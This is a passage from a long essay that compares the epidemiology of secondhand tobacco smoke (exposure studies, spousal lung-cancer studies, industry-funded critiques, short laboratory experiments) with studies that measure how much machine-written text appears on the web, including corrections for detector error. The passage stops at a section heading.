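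The study's basic design was sound. In 16 cities, 1,564 nonsmokers wore one air pump at work and another for the rest of the day. Every hour they wrote down how many cigarettes people were smoking within 100 feet, and they gave saliva samples for a cotinine test. The study concluded that exposure at home was two to four times as high as at work.

The dispute is about what counted as a "smoking workplace", a category that included workplaces that confined smoking to designated areas and even some where the participant saw nobody smoke. Suppose that in three of ten offices people smoke at their desks and the air carries 10 units of nicotine, while in the other seven they smoke in a lounge and the air carries 1 unit. The average is then 3.7 units, a level found in none of the offices. The cigarette counts in the diaries could have been used to separate the two kinds of office, but Jenkins left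 them out of the data he gave OSHA, and he told a hearing that he doubted self-reported figures. In 1997 consultants working for the same industry fund found that smoke levels at work did rise with the number of cigarettes in the diaries.

Barnes and colleagues reanalyzed the study's tables, grouping people by whether smoking was allowed at work. They found that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others. This implies that, where colleagues smoked freely, people who lived with smokers got about as much smoke at work as at home, which is close to what OSHA had assumed. Glantz, one of Barnes's co-authors, was a prominent opponent of the tobacco industry, but the reanalysis used the industry's own data.

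### Counting machine-written pages

Researchers who want to measure how much machine-written text people encounter face the same problem of definition, and they have no equivalent of the saliva test for smoke exposure. They have mostly counted web pages using AI-text detectors, programs that estimate from patterns of wording whether a language model wrote or edited a text.

The largest count is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web, dated January 2019 to August 2026, that the nonprofit Common Crawl had archived. It kept only pages with at least 500 characters of text. It estimates that 23.6 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The study also sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites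 that link to a site. The share was 11.6 per cent in the top tier, which holds sites such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, and 27.5 per cent in the bottom tier of small businesses, local groups and personal sites. It was about 6 per cent for government and university pages. The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

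For the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. Ten per cent of the July 2026 pages showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. The share was over a third among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, drew 33 monthly samples of English pages from the Internet Archive, taking one page per site, and found that by mid-2025 about 35 per cent of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted. The share was lower in newspapers, where a detector flagged 9.1 per cent of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025).

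| Study | What it counted | Corrected for detector error | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages online in August 2026, all languages | Yes | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | Yes | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, dated after ChatGPT's release | No | 35% |
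| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | No | 35% |

### Correcting for detector error

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, and specificity is the share of human texts that it leaves alone. The share it flags is a mixture of correct catches and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

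Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector of machine-written text has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and it flags 300 pages out of 10,000, or 3 per cent. The true share is the flagged share minus the false positive rate (0.03 − 0.02), divided by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate (0.80 − 0.02), which is about 1.3 per cent, or 128 pages. The detector catches roughly 103 of those and wrongly flags 197 human pages, so about two flags in three are false. If specificity were 0.96, false positives alone could account for every flag, and the formula would give a share below zero. When machine-written pages are common, the flagged share can be too low. If the same detector flags 30 per cent of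 pages, the true share is about 36 per cent, because it misses more machine-written pages than it wrongly flags human ones.

Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction. They measured false alarms on web pages from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from a language model, so nearly every flag on those pages is a mistake. They had set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1 per cent of human text in a standard test collection. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only web pages and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. A detector's advertised accuracy can therefore be badly wrong for the pages being studied.

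Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody knows which recent pages a machine wrote. In test collections, Open Pangram caught 72 per cent of fully machine-written English texts but only 36 per cent of those in other languages. The researchers also had to assume that the detectors' accuracy shifted only once, after 2021. Under that assumption, nearly every version of their model put the August 2026 share between 22 and 24 per cent. When they let the false alarm rate change from month to month in a small pilot, the estimates ranged from 9 to 22 per cent. The 23.6 per cent figure is therefore much less certain than its published interval of 22.9 to 24.4 suggests.

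All four studies also used detectors from one company, Pangram, which gave Visokay's team free credits and Dolezal's team a research grant. Both teams state that the company had no say in the research. Visokay's team added a second detector, Binoculars, but it contributed little, since in recent snapshots it flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent detectors would be. False positives are unlikely to have inflated Dolezal's figure much, because a later version of the commercial detector his team used flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

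A detector with known error rates can estimate the share of machine-written text across thousands of pages, but it cannot settle who wrote a particular page. In October 2026 the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put their winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Attributing harm to one text needs other evidence, such as drafts.

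### Why the figures differ

Old pages that are still online, such as a recipe posted in 2012, lower any estimate of the share of machine-written text on the whole web. That is why Pew's share rises from 10 to 35 per cent when old pages are excluded. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random selection. Pew's 35 per cent also describes pages online a year after Dolezal's samples end, so the match between the two figures may be partly luck.

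The gap between Pew's 10 per cent and the 32.8 per cent that Visokay's team found for English-only pages is more puzzling, because both used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, a month apart. Correcting Pew's figure for a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.99 raises it only to about 13 per cent. Page length explains more of the gap. Visokay's team dropped pages with little text, and long pages were twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text. They calculate that without this filter their detector would flag 13 to 19 per cent of English pages. They describe that range as bracketing Pew's result, although 10 lies outside it. Different detection thresholds may account for the rest. Pew's stricter threshold flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, against 4.5 per cent for Visokay's, but a stricter threshold also misses more machine-written text.

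All three headline figures include text that a person wrote and a machine edited. A dog walker who has a chatbot edit her home page counts the same as a company that publishes thousands of generated articles. The 16 Cities Study lowered its average by putting lightly exposed people in the exposed group. Similarly, a broad definition of AI text includes many pages that few readers would complain about, but this makes the total larger.

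### Six claims about what the text does to the web

Exposure matters to a non-user only if the text is worse than what it replaced. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common complaints. For each month, they measured some property of the sampled pages and checked whether it rose or fell with the share of AI text. They also asked 853 American adults whether they agreed with the complaints, with about 300 people judging each one. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship.

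| Complaint | Measure | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Public agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| Factual errors are more common | Share of checked claims found false | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
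| Text is longer and emptier | How far a file shrinks when compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Individual styles are vanishing | Overlap in short strings of letters | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

The data supported two of the six. Pages that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. Page type could confound both results, because businesses may use AI mostly for marketing copy, which was already positive and repetitive long before 2022. The monthly correlations are also weak evidence, because the AI share rose throughout the period and so will correlate with anything else that was rising.

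The result on factual errors is the most likely to mislead. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five articles. That makes at most 250 article checks across 33 months, or seven or eight a month, and some of those were duplicates to test whether the checkers agreed. If one claim in twenty is false, checkers would find one or two false claims in a typical month, and could easily find none or four by chance. The study could have detected a very large increase in false claims but not a moderate one, so "no significant evidence" here is far from evidence of no effect.

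The public is much more certain of these harms than the data justify. Three-quarters of respondents agreed that they were encountering more false information, though the published percentages for that question add up to 110, so at least one is wrong. Among respondents who took a side, 88 per cent of those who rarely used AI agreed with the complaints, compared with 76 per cent of regular users. People with a low opinion of AI agreed even more often. Similarly, the Tobacco Institute's pollsters found in 1978 that most Americans already thought secondhand smoke was hazardous, before the main studies had appeared. Those Americans turned out to be right, but their confidence was not evidence of the hazard.

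The survey and the page counts may also measure different things, since respondents described what they encounter and Dolezal's team sampled what exists on the web. Someone who mostly uses a few social media sites could be seeing far more false material than before, even if the average web page is as accurate as ever.

### Pages published and pages read

Exposure depends on which pages people visit, and most of the growth in AI text has come from the least connected sites, which most people rarely visit. Visokay's team partly account for this with PageRank, which approximates how often someone clicking links at random would land on each site. On average over their snapshots, the top tier held 4.2 per cent of pages but 30.2 per cent of this hypothetical traffic. With each tier weighted by its share of traffic, the random surfer would encounter AI text on between 16 and 21 per cent of pages,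 instead of 23.6 per cent without the weighting. But real people use search engines and apps and return to the same few sites rather than clicking at random, and Common Crawl misses much of the large social media platforms.

Page counts are close to the right measure of exposure for one group of non-users, the developers who gather training data from Common Crawl. The share of machine-written pages in Common Crawl approximates the share in their training data before filtering. This exposure is the starting point for worries about model collapse, the loss of quality in models trained on the output of earlier ones.

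For readers, the nearest counterpart to cotinine would be a record of the pages people opened, combined with a detector. Part of that record already exists. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) uses a panel run by the measurement company Comscore, which logs the addresses and times of web pages that a large sample of American households visit on desktop computers. A researcher could save the text of each page when a panel member opens it, run a detector on the text and correct the total for the detector's errors. This would give the share of each person's reading that a machine wrote. Chatbot sessions should be counted separately, because someone who asks a chatbot a question has chosen the exposure, as a smoker has.

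A browsing log checked with an AI detector would be more useful than a questionnaire, since readers often cannot tell when text is machine-written. When researchers examined 200 flagged newspaper articles by hand, only 7 disclosed any use of AI. But a desktop panel misses phones, and detectors are unreliable on passages shorter than about 50 words, which excludes most comments and posts. A browsing log also records only what was in front of a person, much as the air pumps in the 16 Cities Study measured smoke in the air and not the amount absorbed, which cotinine shows. To measure what readers took in, researchers would have to ask panel members afterwards what they remembered and believed.

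## Epidemiology: lung cancer in nonsmokers married to smokers

Cotinine can show that a nonsmoker breathed someone else's smoke, but not that the smoke made her ill. To find that out, epidemiologists had to compare nonsmokers whose exposure differed for decades, because lung cancer develops slowly. They compared nonsmoking women married to smokers with those married to nonsmokers. If secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, the women married to smokers should get it more often.

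### Japan, Greece and the United States in 1981

In late 1965, public health nurses and midwives in six Japanese prefectures collected a one-page questionnaire on smoking, drinking, diet and work from nearly everyone aged 40 or over. Akiba and Kinjo (2020), in *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, put the response at 94.8 per cent of residents of that age in that year's census. Takeshi Hirayama, an epidemiologist at Japan's National Cancer Centre, then matched the answers to death certificates. Because husbands and wives had answered separately, he could look up how much each nonsmoking woman's husband smoked, although he had not planned the survey as a study of secondhand smoke.

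Hirayama (1981), in *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*, followed 91,540 nonsmoking wives for 14 years, and 174 of them died of lung cancer. The yearly death rate from lung cancer was 8.7 per 100,000 among women whose husbands smoked rarely or never, 14.0 among those whose husbands were ex-smokers or smoked up to 19 cigarettes a day, and 18.1 among those whose husbands smoked 20 or more. Compared with the first group, the relative risks in the other two were 1.61 and 2.08. A trend that strong would arise by chance about once in a thousand studies.

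Hirayama also looked for other explanations. Wives of daily drinkers had a relative risk of only 1.18, which could easily be chance. If smokers' wives were dying of something that goes with a husband's bad habits, such as poverty, drinkers' wives would probably show it too. City air could also have been the cause, but the pattern appeared in farming families as well. He found no link between husbands' smoking and heart disease in their wives. Health agencies now list heart disease among the effects of secondhand smoke, so his method could evidently miss a real effect.

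Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues in Athens ran a case-control study, which starts with people who have the disease and people who don't, and asks both about their past. They compared 51 women with lung cancer to 163 women in an orthopaedic hospital. Smokers' wives had roughly double the risk of nonsmokers' wives, and an enlarged version two years later found 2.13 times the risk, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.19 to 3.83. But one physician did all the interviews and almost certainly knew which women had cancer. About a third of the diagnoses were also based only on X-rays and clinical signs, with no examination of cells or tissue.

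Lawrence Garfinkel of the American Cancer Society found a much weaker association. Among 176,739 nonsmoking women in the society's survey, he estimated a relative risk of 1.18 for those married to smokers, with a confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.54. The risk didn't rise with the amount the husband smoked. It was 1.27 for wives of men who smoked fewer than 20 cigarettes a day and 1.10 for wives of heavier smokers.

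The tobacco industry commissioned a critique of Hirayama's paper from the statistician Nathan Mantel and advertised it alongside a carefully worded account of Garfinkel's result. Ong and Glantz report in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* that the advertisements reached an estimated 80 per cent of Americans. They also cite a 1981 industry memorandum recording that the companies' own scientists thought Hirayama was right. In an unusual step, the *British Medical Journal* printed Mantel's criticisms, which he had addressed to the Tobacco Institute, so that Hirayama could answer them.

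### What a marriage measures

Marriage to a smoker is a crude measure of exposure, but people generally know whether their spouse smokes, the exposure often lasts for decades, and large surveys had already recorded spouses' smoking. The cotinine tests also showed that nonsmokers married to smokers received a higher dose of smoke on average.

Reports of a spouse's smoking are sometimes wrong. Lee, Chamberlain and Alderson (1986), in *Relationship of passive smoking to risk of lung cancer*, asked both partners in 59 English couples whether one of them had smoked during the marriage. The partners disagreed in nine couples, and the disagreements ran in both directions. Random errors like these put some people in the wrong exposure group and pull the relative risk towards 1, so they can hide a harm but will rarely produce a false one.

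The dose-response pattern in Japan strengthened the evidence that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, because any other explanation would also have to account for it. An unnoticed cause would need to be more common among wives of light smokers than among wives of nonsmokers, and most common among wives of heavy smokers. Secret smoking by some of the wives would produce the same pattern if those married to heavier smokers smoked more.

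Measuring the dose in the body gave a separate check on the size of the effect. In *Passive smoking*, Peto and Doll (1986) calculated from British cotinine tests that a smoker's spouse absorbs as much nicotine as she would from smoking a tenth of a cigarette a day, which suggests about 10 per cent more lung cancer. The wives in Hirayama's study seemed to suffer as much harm as people who smoked five cigarettes a day. Peto and Doll distrusted the extrapolation, pointing out that some potent carcinogens are up to 100 times more concentrated in the smoke from a burning tip than in the smoke a smoker inhales. Even so, the dose made a doubling of risk hard to believe and an increase of 10 or 20 per cent quite plausible.

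### Wives who smoked in secret

The main objection to these studies is that some of the "nonsmokers" smoked. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so a woman who conceals her smoking is more likely to have a husband who smokes than a true nonsmoker is. If her own smoking gives her lung cancer, the study wrongly counts her as a nonsmoker who developed cancer while exposed to her husband's smoke.

Suppose that secondhand smoke is harmless and that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 10. Suppose also that 4 per cent of the supposedly nonsmoking women with smoking husbands smoke secretly, and 2 per cent of the others do. If a true nonsmoker's risk is 1, the averages are:

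smokers' wives: 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.36

other wives: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18

The relative risk is 1.36 divided by 1.18, or about 1.15, although nobody has been harmed by anyone else's smoke.

The result depends heavily on the concealed smokers' risk of lung cancer. If most of them smoke lightly or quit long ago, and have only twice a nonsmoker's risk, the same calculation gives 1.04 divided by 1.02, or 1.02. Peter Lee, a statistician who consulted for the tobacco industry, and Nicholas Wald's group in London argued mainly about these inputs.

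In *Does breathing other people's tobacco smoke cause lung cancer?*, Wald, Nanchahal and colleagues (1986) estimated that about 7 per cent of people who have ever smoked are misclassified as lifelong nonsmokers. They drew on two sources. In four studies that measured nicotine or cotinine, 11 of 690 people who said they didn't smoke had levels typical of smokers. In a British survey that questioned the same people repeatedly, 4.9 per cent of those who had once reported smoking later said they never had. Most of the misclassified people were former smokers who had smoked little and stopped at least ten years earlier, and the current smokers among them smoked about a quarter as much as other current smokers. Wald and colleagues therefore assumed that the misclassified people had twice a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer.

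They then applied the correction to the combined result of 13 studies, a relative risk of 1.35. It fell to 1.30.

A second correction raised the estimate to allow for the smoke that women with nonsmoking husbands breathe outside the home. If this background smoke adds an excess risk of *d*, and smokers' wives breathe three times as much smoke, the observed relative risk is (1 + 3*d*) / (1 + *d*). Setting this equal to 1.30 gives a *d* of about 0.18, and a relative risk of 1.53 for smokers' wives compared with women who breathe no smoke. Wald and colleagues concluded that smoke caused about a third of the lung cancers in nonsmokers who lived with smokers.

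Lee and colleagues thought bias was the more likely explanation for the larger results. Their best example was Garfinkel's 1985 American case-control study, which found a relative risk of 1.66 using smoking histories from hospital notes. The figure fell to 1.31 when Garfinkel's team checked the histories against other sources. Lee argued for assuming a higher rate of concealed smoking than Wald had, and a tenfold rather than threefold risk for concealed smokers who still smoked. Tobacco companies funded Lee's study, but the objection is sound, and Wald's group had accepted it in principle.

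Japan was the hardest case for Lee's explanation. Women who smoked there had only about 3.8 times the lung cancer risk of nonsmokers with nonsmoking husbands, so it would take many hidden smokers to produce Hirayama's result. Even if no nonsmokers' wives smoked secretly, about 22 per cent of light smokers' wives and 39 per cent of heavy smokers' wives would have had to. Together they would make up about a fifth of all the women he followed, in a country where 15 per cent of women smoked openly. If some nonsmokers' wives also smoked secretly, the required share would be higher.

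The tobacco industry set out to show that concealment of smoking in Japan was that common. Hong and Bero's *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* reconstructs the project from internal documents. Chris Proctor, a British American Tobacco scientist, ran the study behind the scenes, a law firm managed it, and company officials discussed ways to hide their part in it. Two Japanese researchers were to be the authors, but the published paper listed only Lee. It acknowledged funding from tobacco companies. According to Hong and Bero, urine tests indicated that 22 of 106 women who claimed never to have smoked were misclassified.

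Taken at face value, that rate is about high enough to explain away Hirayama's result. But it describes women in the early 1990s, 25 years after the original survey, and it would account for the result only if nearly all the secret smokers had smoking husbands. Lee, Forey and colleagues (2018), in *The relationship of cigarette smoking in Japan to lung cancer*, have since suggested that less accurate reporting may help explain why smoking appears to raise lung cancer risk less in Japan than in the West. Some women in Hirayama's survey probably concealed their smoking, but it is unlikely that enough did to erase his finding.

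Better data collection was more persuasive than any of these adjustments. *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Lung Cancer in Nonsmoking Women* (Fontham, Correa and colleagues, 1994) covered women in five American metropolitan areas and used urine tests to exclude current smokers. Women whose husbands smoked still had a relative risk of 1.29, with a confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.60.

### How the estimate settled

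Most of the early studies were too small to measure an effect of this size. With equal numbers of exposed and unexposed women, a study needs about 65 cases of lung cancer for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a relative risk of 2, and about 940 for a relative risk of 1.2. Cases in nonsmokers are hard to find because most people with lung cancer have smoked. Of 792 lung cancer patients who answered Lee's questions in hospital, only 44 had never smoked.

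A small study that finds no clear effect is easy to misuse. Lee's follow-up of married patients gave a relative risk of 1.11, with a confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.4, so it was consistent with both no effect and a doubling of risk. In June 1986 *The Times* of London reported the study under the headline "no significant danger" and said it involved over 12,000 people. Peto and Doll replied that the result rested on 47 lung cancer patients. By then the industry's Tobacco Advisory Council had sent the article to every Member of Parliament.

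Many individual studies were too small to give precise estimates, so researchers combined their results through meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise studies. The combined estimates put the relative risk of lung cancer for nonsmokers married to smokers, compared with nonsmokers married to nonsmokers, well under 2.

| Analysis | Evidence | Relative risk | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
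| Wald and colleagues, 1986 | 13 studies | 1.35 | 1.19–1.54 |
| Tweedie and Mengersen, 1992 | 26 studies of women | 1.17 | 1.06–1.28 |
| EPA, 1992 | 11 American studies | 1.19 | 1.04–1.35 (90%) |
| Hackshaw, Law and Wald, 1997 | 37 studies | 1.24 | 1.13–1.36 |
| Japanese studies, 2016 | 9 studies | 1.28 | 1.10–1.48 |

The intervals are 95 per cent except where marked. The EPA's figure includes a correction for people who hid their smoking, and the others are uncorrected or adjust for this separately.

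Tweedie and Mengersen got the lowest estimate partly because they included a large American doctoral thesis with a relative risk of 0.87, which other reviewers had left out because it was hard to obtain. They were right to include it. Researchers are more likely to publish positive results, so pooling only published papers can overstate an effect. They then subtracted 0.12 to correct for smokers who had reported being nonsmokers, a correction taken from an EPA draft, which left 1.05. Allowing for background smoke raised the estimate to about 1.08. For the American studies alone they found 1.10, with an interval that included 1, and the same subtraction would have eliminated the excess.

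Hackshaw, Law and Wald (1997), in *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke*, analysed 4,626 cases and estimated an excess risk of 24 per cent. Adjusting for concealed smoking, background exposure and diet changed the estimate to 26 per cent, with an interval of 7 to 47 per cent. Diet matters because smokers' households may eat fewer vegetables, which could raise a wife's risk independently of smoke. Extrapolating from smokers' risk, they got 19 per cent, whereas Tweedie and Mengersen had calculated about 7 per cent from similar evidence. The extrapolation therefore supports a small effect but does not establish its size.

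More recent work has not changed the estimate much. Akiba and Kinjo report the Japanese figure of 1.28, and *Second-Hand Smoke Exposure and Risk of Lung Cancer Among Nonsmokers*, a 2025 review of American research, includes a study in which women with smoking husbands died of lung cancer 20 per cent more often. The evidence best supports an excess risk of 20 to 30 per cent. Hirayama was right that smokers' wives had a higher risk, but he probably overestimated the increase.

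### The EPA's interval and the courts

In its December 1992 report, the EPA estimated that nonsmoking American women with smoking husbands had a 19 per cent higher risk of lung cancer than those with nonsmoking husbands. It gave a 90 per cent confidence interval, although an earlier draft had used the conventional 95 per cent. A 90 per cent interval is narrower and so more likely to exclude a relative risk of 1, which would mean no effect. The agency reasoned that because smoking causes lung cancer in smokers, it needed to test only whether secondhand smoke raised the risk, and a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level corresponds to a 90 per cent interval.

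The reasoning is defensible, but changing the standard partway through an assessment looks bad, and the agency's opponents exploited it. The change also appears to have been unnecessary, because the 95 per cent interval recalculated from the published figures is about 1.02 to 1.39, which still excludes 1, though barely.

In *Smoke and Mirrors*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute in 1993, Huber, Brockie and Mahajan also argued that the EPA had wrongly treated secondhand smoke as if it were the smoke that smokers inhale. Of the thousands of compounds in cigarette smoke, they wrote, instruments can detect only 50 to 100 in ordinary indoor air, usually at very low levels. Formaldehyde from smoke, for example, rarely exceeds 40 micrograms per cubic metre, far below the 1,500 they gave as the safe limit.

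Checking the ingredients of smoke one at a time gives weak evidence when nobody knows which ones cause cancer. Huber and his two co-authors, all doctors, wrote that no one had identified the main carcinogen in cigarette smoke, but that is no reason to doubt that smoking kills smokers. Studies of exposed people avoid this problem, and the three doctors acknowledged that reasonable scientists could disagree about what those studies showed.

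Tobacco growers and cigarette companies sued the EPA in North Carolina. In July 1998 Judge William Osteen struck down the report's findings on lung cancer. He held that the agency had committed to a conclusion before doing the research, had chosen selectively among the available studies, and had changed its statistical standard to reach the result it wanted. He also found that it had failed to give industry the role that Congress required. Osteen had ruled the year before that the Food and Drug Administration could regulate tobacco, so he was not simply an ally of the industry.

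In December 2002 a federal appeals court vacated Osteen's decision because the EPA's report regulated nobody and so was not a final agency action that a court could review. Neither side can fairly cite the litigation as a verdict on whether secondhand smoke causes cancer. Osteen's criticisms of the EPA's procedure are still worth reading, but even if they are all correct, the studies by Fontham and others don't depend on the agency's conduct.

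### "Sound science"

After the EPA report, Philip Morris paid a public relations firm, APCO, to set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, with a former governor of New Mexico as its chairman. The coalition began work in 1993 and campaigned on many subjects besides tobacco, so that cigarettes would seem like just one of many examples of government overreach. Company documents later made public show that discrediting the EPA report was a central purpose.

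The company also promoted rules for "good epidemiological practice". Under one proposal, regulators would disregard relative risks of 2 or less as too weak to rely on. They would then have dismissed the evidence on secondhand smoke, however many studies there were.

The proposal has some merit because small relative risks are more vulnerable to bias. In the calculation about secret smokers, an error of only two percentage points can produce a relative risk of 1.15. But it is more sensible to estimate the likely bias and compare it with the result. A fixed threshold of 2 would treat one poor study with a relative risk of 1.3 the same as 37 studies that agree on about 1.25. It would also ignore small increases in each person's risk, even when they affect millions of people.

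### Enstrom and Kabat

James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat published the best-known negative study in the *British Medical Journal* in May 2003. They used the Californian part of the American Cancer Society's survey, which Garfinkel had also used for his 1981 result, and extended the follow-up to 1998. Among 35,561 people who had never smoked and whose spouses' smoking habits were known, the relative risk of lung cancer was 0.99 for women with smoking husbands (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.37) and 0.75 for men with smoking wives (0.42 to 1.35). They concluded that the link between secondhand smoke and both lung cancer and heart disease might be "considerably weaker than generally believed".

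The Cancer Society paid for the original survey, and a California research programme funded by cigarette taxes supported the early part of Enstrom's follow-up. When that programme declined to continue its funding, Enstrom turned to the Center for Indoor Air Research, the tobacco industry fund that had also paid for the 16 Cities Study. The paper disclosed all this. In Enstrom (2007), *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he insists that the industry had no part in conducting or writing the study, and that he took its money because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere.

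The Cancer Society issued a press release condemning the paper as a tobacco industry study before the full version was public. Its scientific objection was that in 1959 almost everyone breathed other people's smoke, so marriage could not separate the exposed from the unexposed. Enstrom called this false and cited a 1999 survey in which 61.7 per cent of the never-smoking women with never-smoking husbands reported no regular exposure to smoke. But about 38 per cent did report it, a substantial share for a group meant to be unexposed. The survey also asked elderly survivors about smoke four decades after the study began. Another weakness of the study is that it kept counting a wife as exposed even if her husband, who smoked in 1959, had quit or died long before 1998.

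These problems bias the result towards a relative risk of 1, and the confidence interval for women includes the pooled estimates of 1.2 to 1.3. Enstrom and Kabat's study is therefore a reason to lower the average slightly, but it doesn't contradict the other studies. Jonathan Samet, a prominent epidemiologist, told the *Los Angeles Times* that one very flawed study "just doesn't contribute". That goes too far, because excluding inconvenient studies from a pool is as damaging as excluding unpublished ones.

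Enstrom has a fair complaint about how his critics argued. By his count, only about 3 per cent of the more than 150 online responses to the paper referred to its data. Phillips (2007), in *Warning*, defended him and described similar treatment of his own research, part of which the smokeless tobacco industry funded. But Phillips also wrote that the evidence on smoke, together with people's dislike of breathing it, was quite enough to justify banning smoking in indoor public places.

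### A 20 per cent effect from other people's AI

Suppose reading machine-written health pages makes people 20 per cent more likely to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Nobody would notice this from individual cases, because many people stop anyway, and the reading would cause only about one in six of the stoppages among readers of these pages.

A study could detect a 20 per cent increase in harm among people exposed to others' use of AI, but only if the outcome is well defined. "Being misinformed" is too vague, but stopping a prescribed medicine can be measured, because pharmacies record whether patients collect their prescriptions. If 5 per cent of patients normally stop within a year, the study would need about 16,000 people, half of them exposed, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. For a harm that affects one person in a thousand each year, such as losing money to a caller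 with a cloned voice, it would need more than 800,000.

The study would also need exposure data for each person, not just national trends. It probably wouldn't have an unexposed group, a problem the Cancer Society also raised about 1959. Researchers would need a lasting circumstance, like marriage to a smoker, that gives some people several times the exposure of others for reasons unconnected with their health. One possibility is which search engine or news app came installed on their phones.

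Studies of chatbots would include secret users, as studies of secondhand smoke included secret smokers. Some people will tell researchers that they never use chatbots when they do, particularly at schools and workplaces that forbid it, and they are likely to have friends and partners who use them as well. If a chatbot gave one of these people bad medical advice, researchers would wrongly attribute the harm to other people's chatbot output that the person had read. Browsing logs would identify some secret users, as urine tests identified some secret smokers in Fontham's study, but they would miss people who use a chatbot on a second phone.

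One study that got all of this right would not be enough. The pooled estimate for smoke is credible because researchers in Japan, Greece, the United States and elsewhere made different mistakes and mostly found excess lung cancer anyway. Studies of AI that all used Pangram's detectors would share any errors those detectors make. They would also lack the EPA's justification for a one-sided test, because AI has no established harm to heavy users that would predict a smaller harm to bystanders.

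## Controlled experiments on people: brief smoke exposure and synthetic media

Studies of smokers' wives could not assign exposure at random, so some hidden difference between the groups was always possible. Researchers who control the exposure can remove that doubt. They can put the same volunteer in clean air one day and smoky air another, or choose at random who watches a faked video. But ethics committees will not approve an exposure that is likely to do lasting damage, and researchers cannot keep volunteers in a laboratory for decades. These experiments therefore measure small, short-term changes, and other evidence has to establish whether those changes lead to harm.

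### Thirty minutes in a smoking room

Otsuka, Watanabe and colleagues (2001), in *Acute Effects of Passive Smoking on the Coronary Circulation*, examined 30 healthy Japanese men with an average age of 27, half of them smokers, before and after 30 minutes of breathing other people's smoke. They gave each man a drug that increases blood flow to the heart, then divided the speed of the blood under the drug by its speed at rest. This ratio, the coronary flow velocity reserve, indicates how much the heart's blood supply can rise when it has to work harder. Among the nonsmokers, the ratio fell from 4.4 to 3.4, slightly below the smokers' starting value of 3.6. Blood flow at rest did not change.

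The probable cause is a disturbance of the endothelium, the layer of cells that lines the arteries and helps them widen. Endothelial dysfunction is an early step towards atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits that clogs arteries over many years. The Institute of Medicine's *Experimental Studies Relevant to the Pathophysiology of Secondhand Smoke* describes a better-controlled experiment in which Heiss and colleagues exposed healthy nonsmokers to 30 minutes of smoke on one day and clean air on another. The volunteers' arteries widened less after the smoke. The review *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Cardiovascular Disease* reports that the ten volunteers' arteries recovered within two and a half hours, but signs of endothelial damage remained in their blood a day later.

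Other laboratories found no effect on the arteries. Kato and colleagues exposed 12 nonsmokers to smoke under clear plastic hoods for 15 minutes and saw no change in how their blood vessels widened. Hausberg and Somers also found no change in the forearms of 16 others. In a 2006 study, 30 minutes of exposure did reduce widening in nonsmokers. The longer exposure may explain the difference, but it may also be due to chance because there were so few volunteers.

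Smoke also made nonsmokers' platelets, the cell fragments that form blood clots, more likely to clump together after 20 minutes of exposure. The Institute of Medicine cautions that researchers have not validated most of these measurements as clinical tests and do not agree that they predict disease.

A laboratory experiment could not realistically count heart attacks instead. If a person's chance of a heart attack on a given day were 1 in 100,000, and half an hour of smoke doubled it, the experiment would need nearly five million people, half of them exposed, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

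### Siegel's critique and the replies

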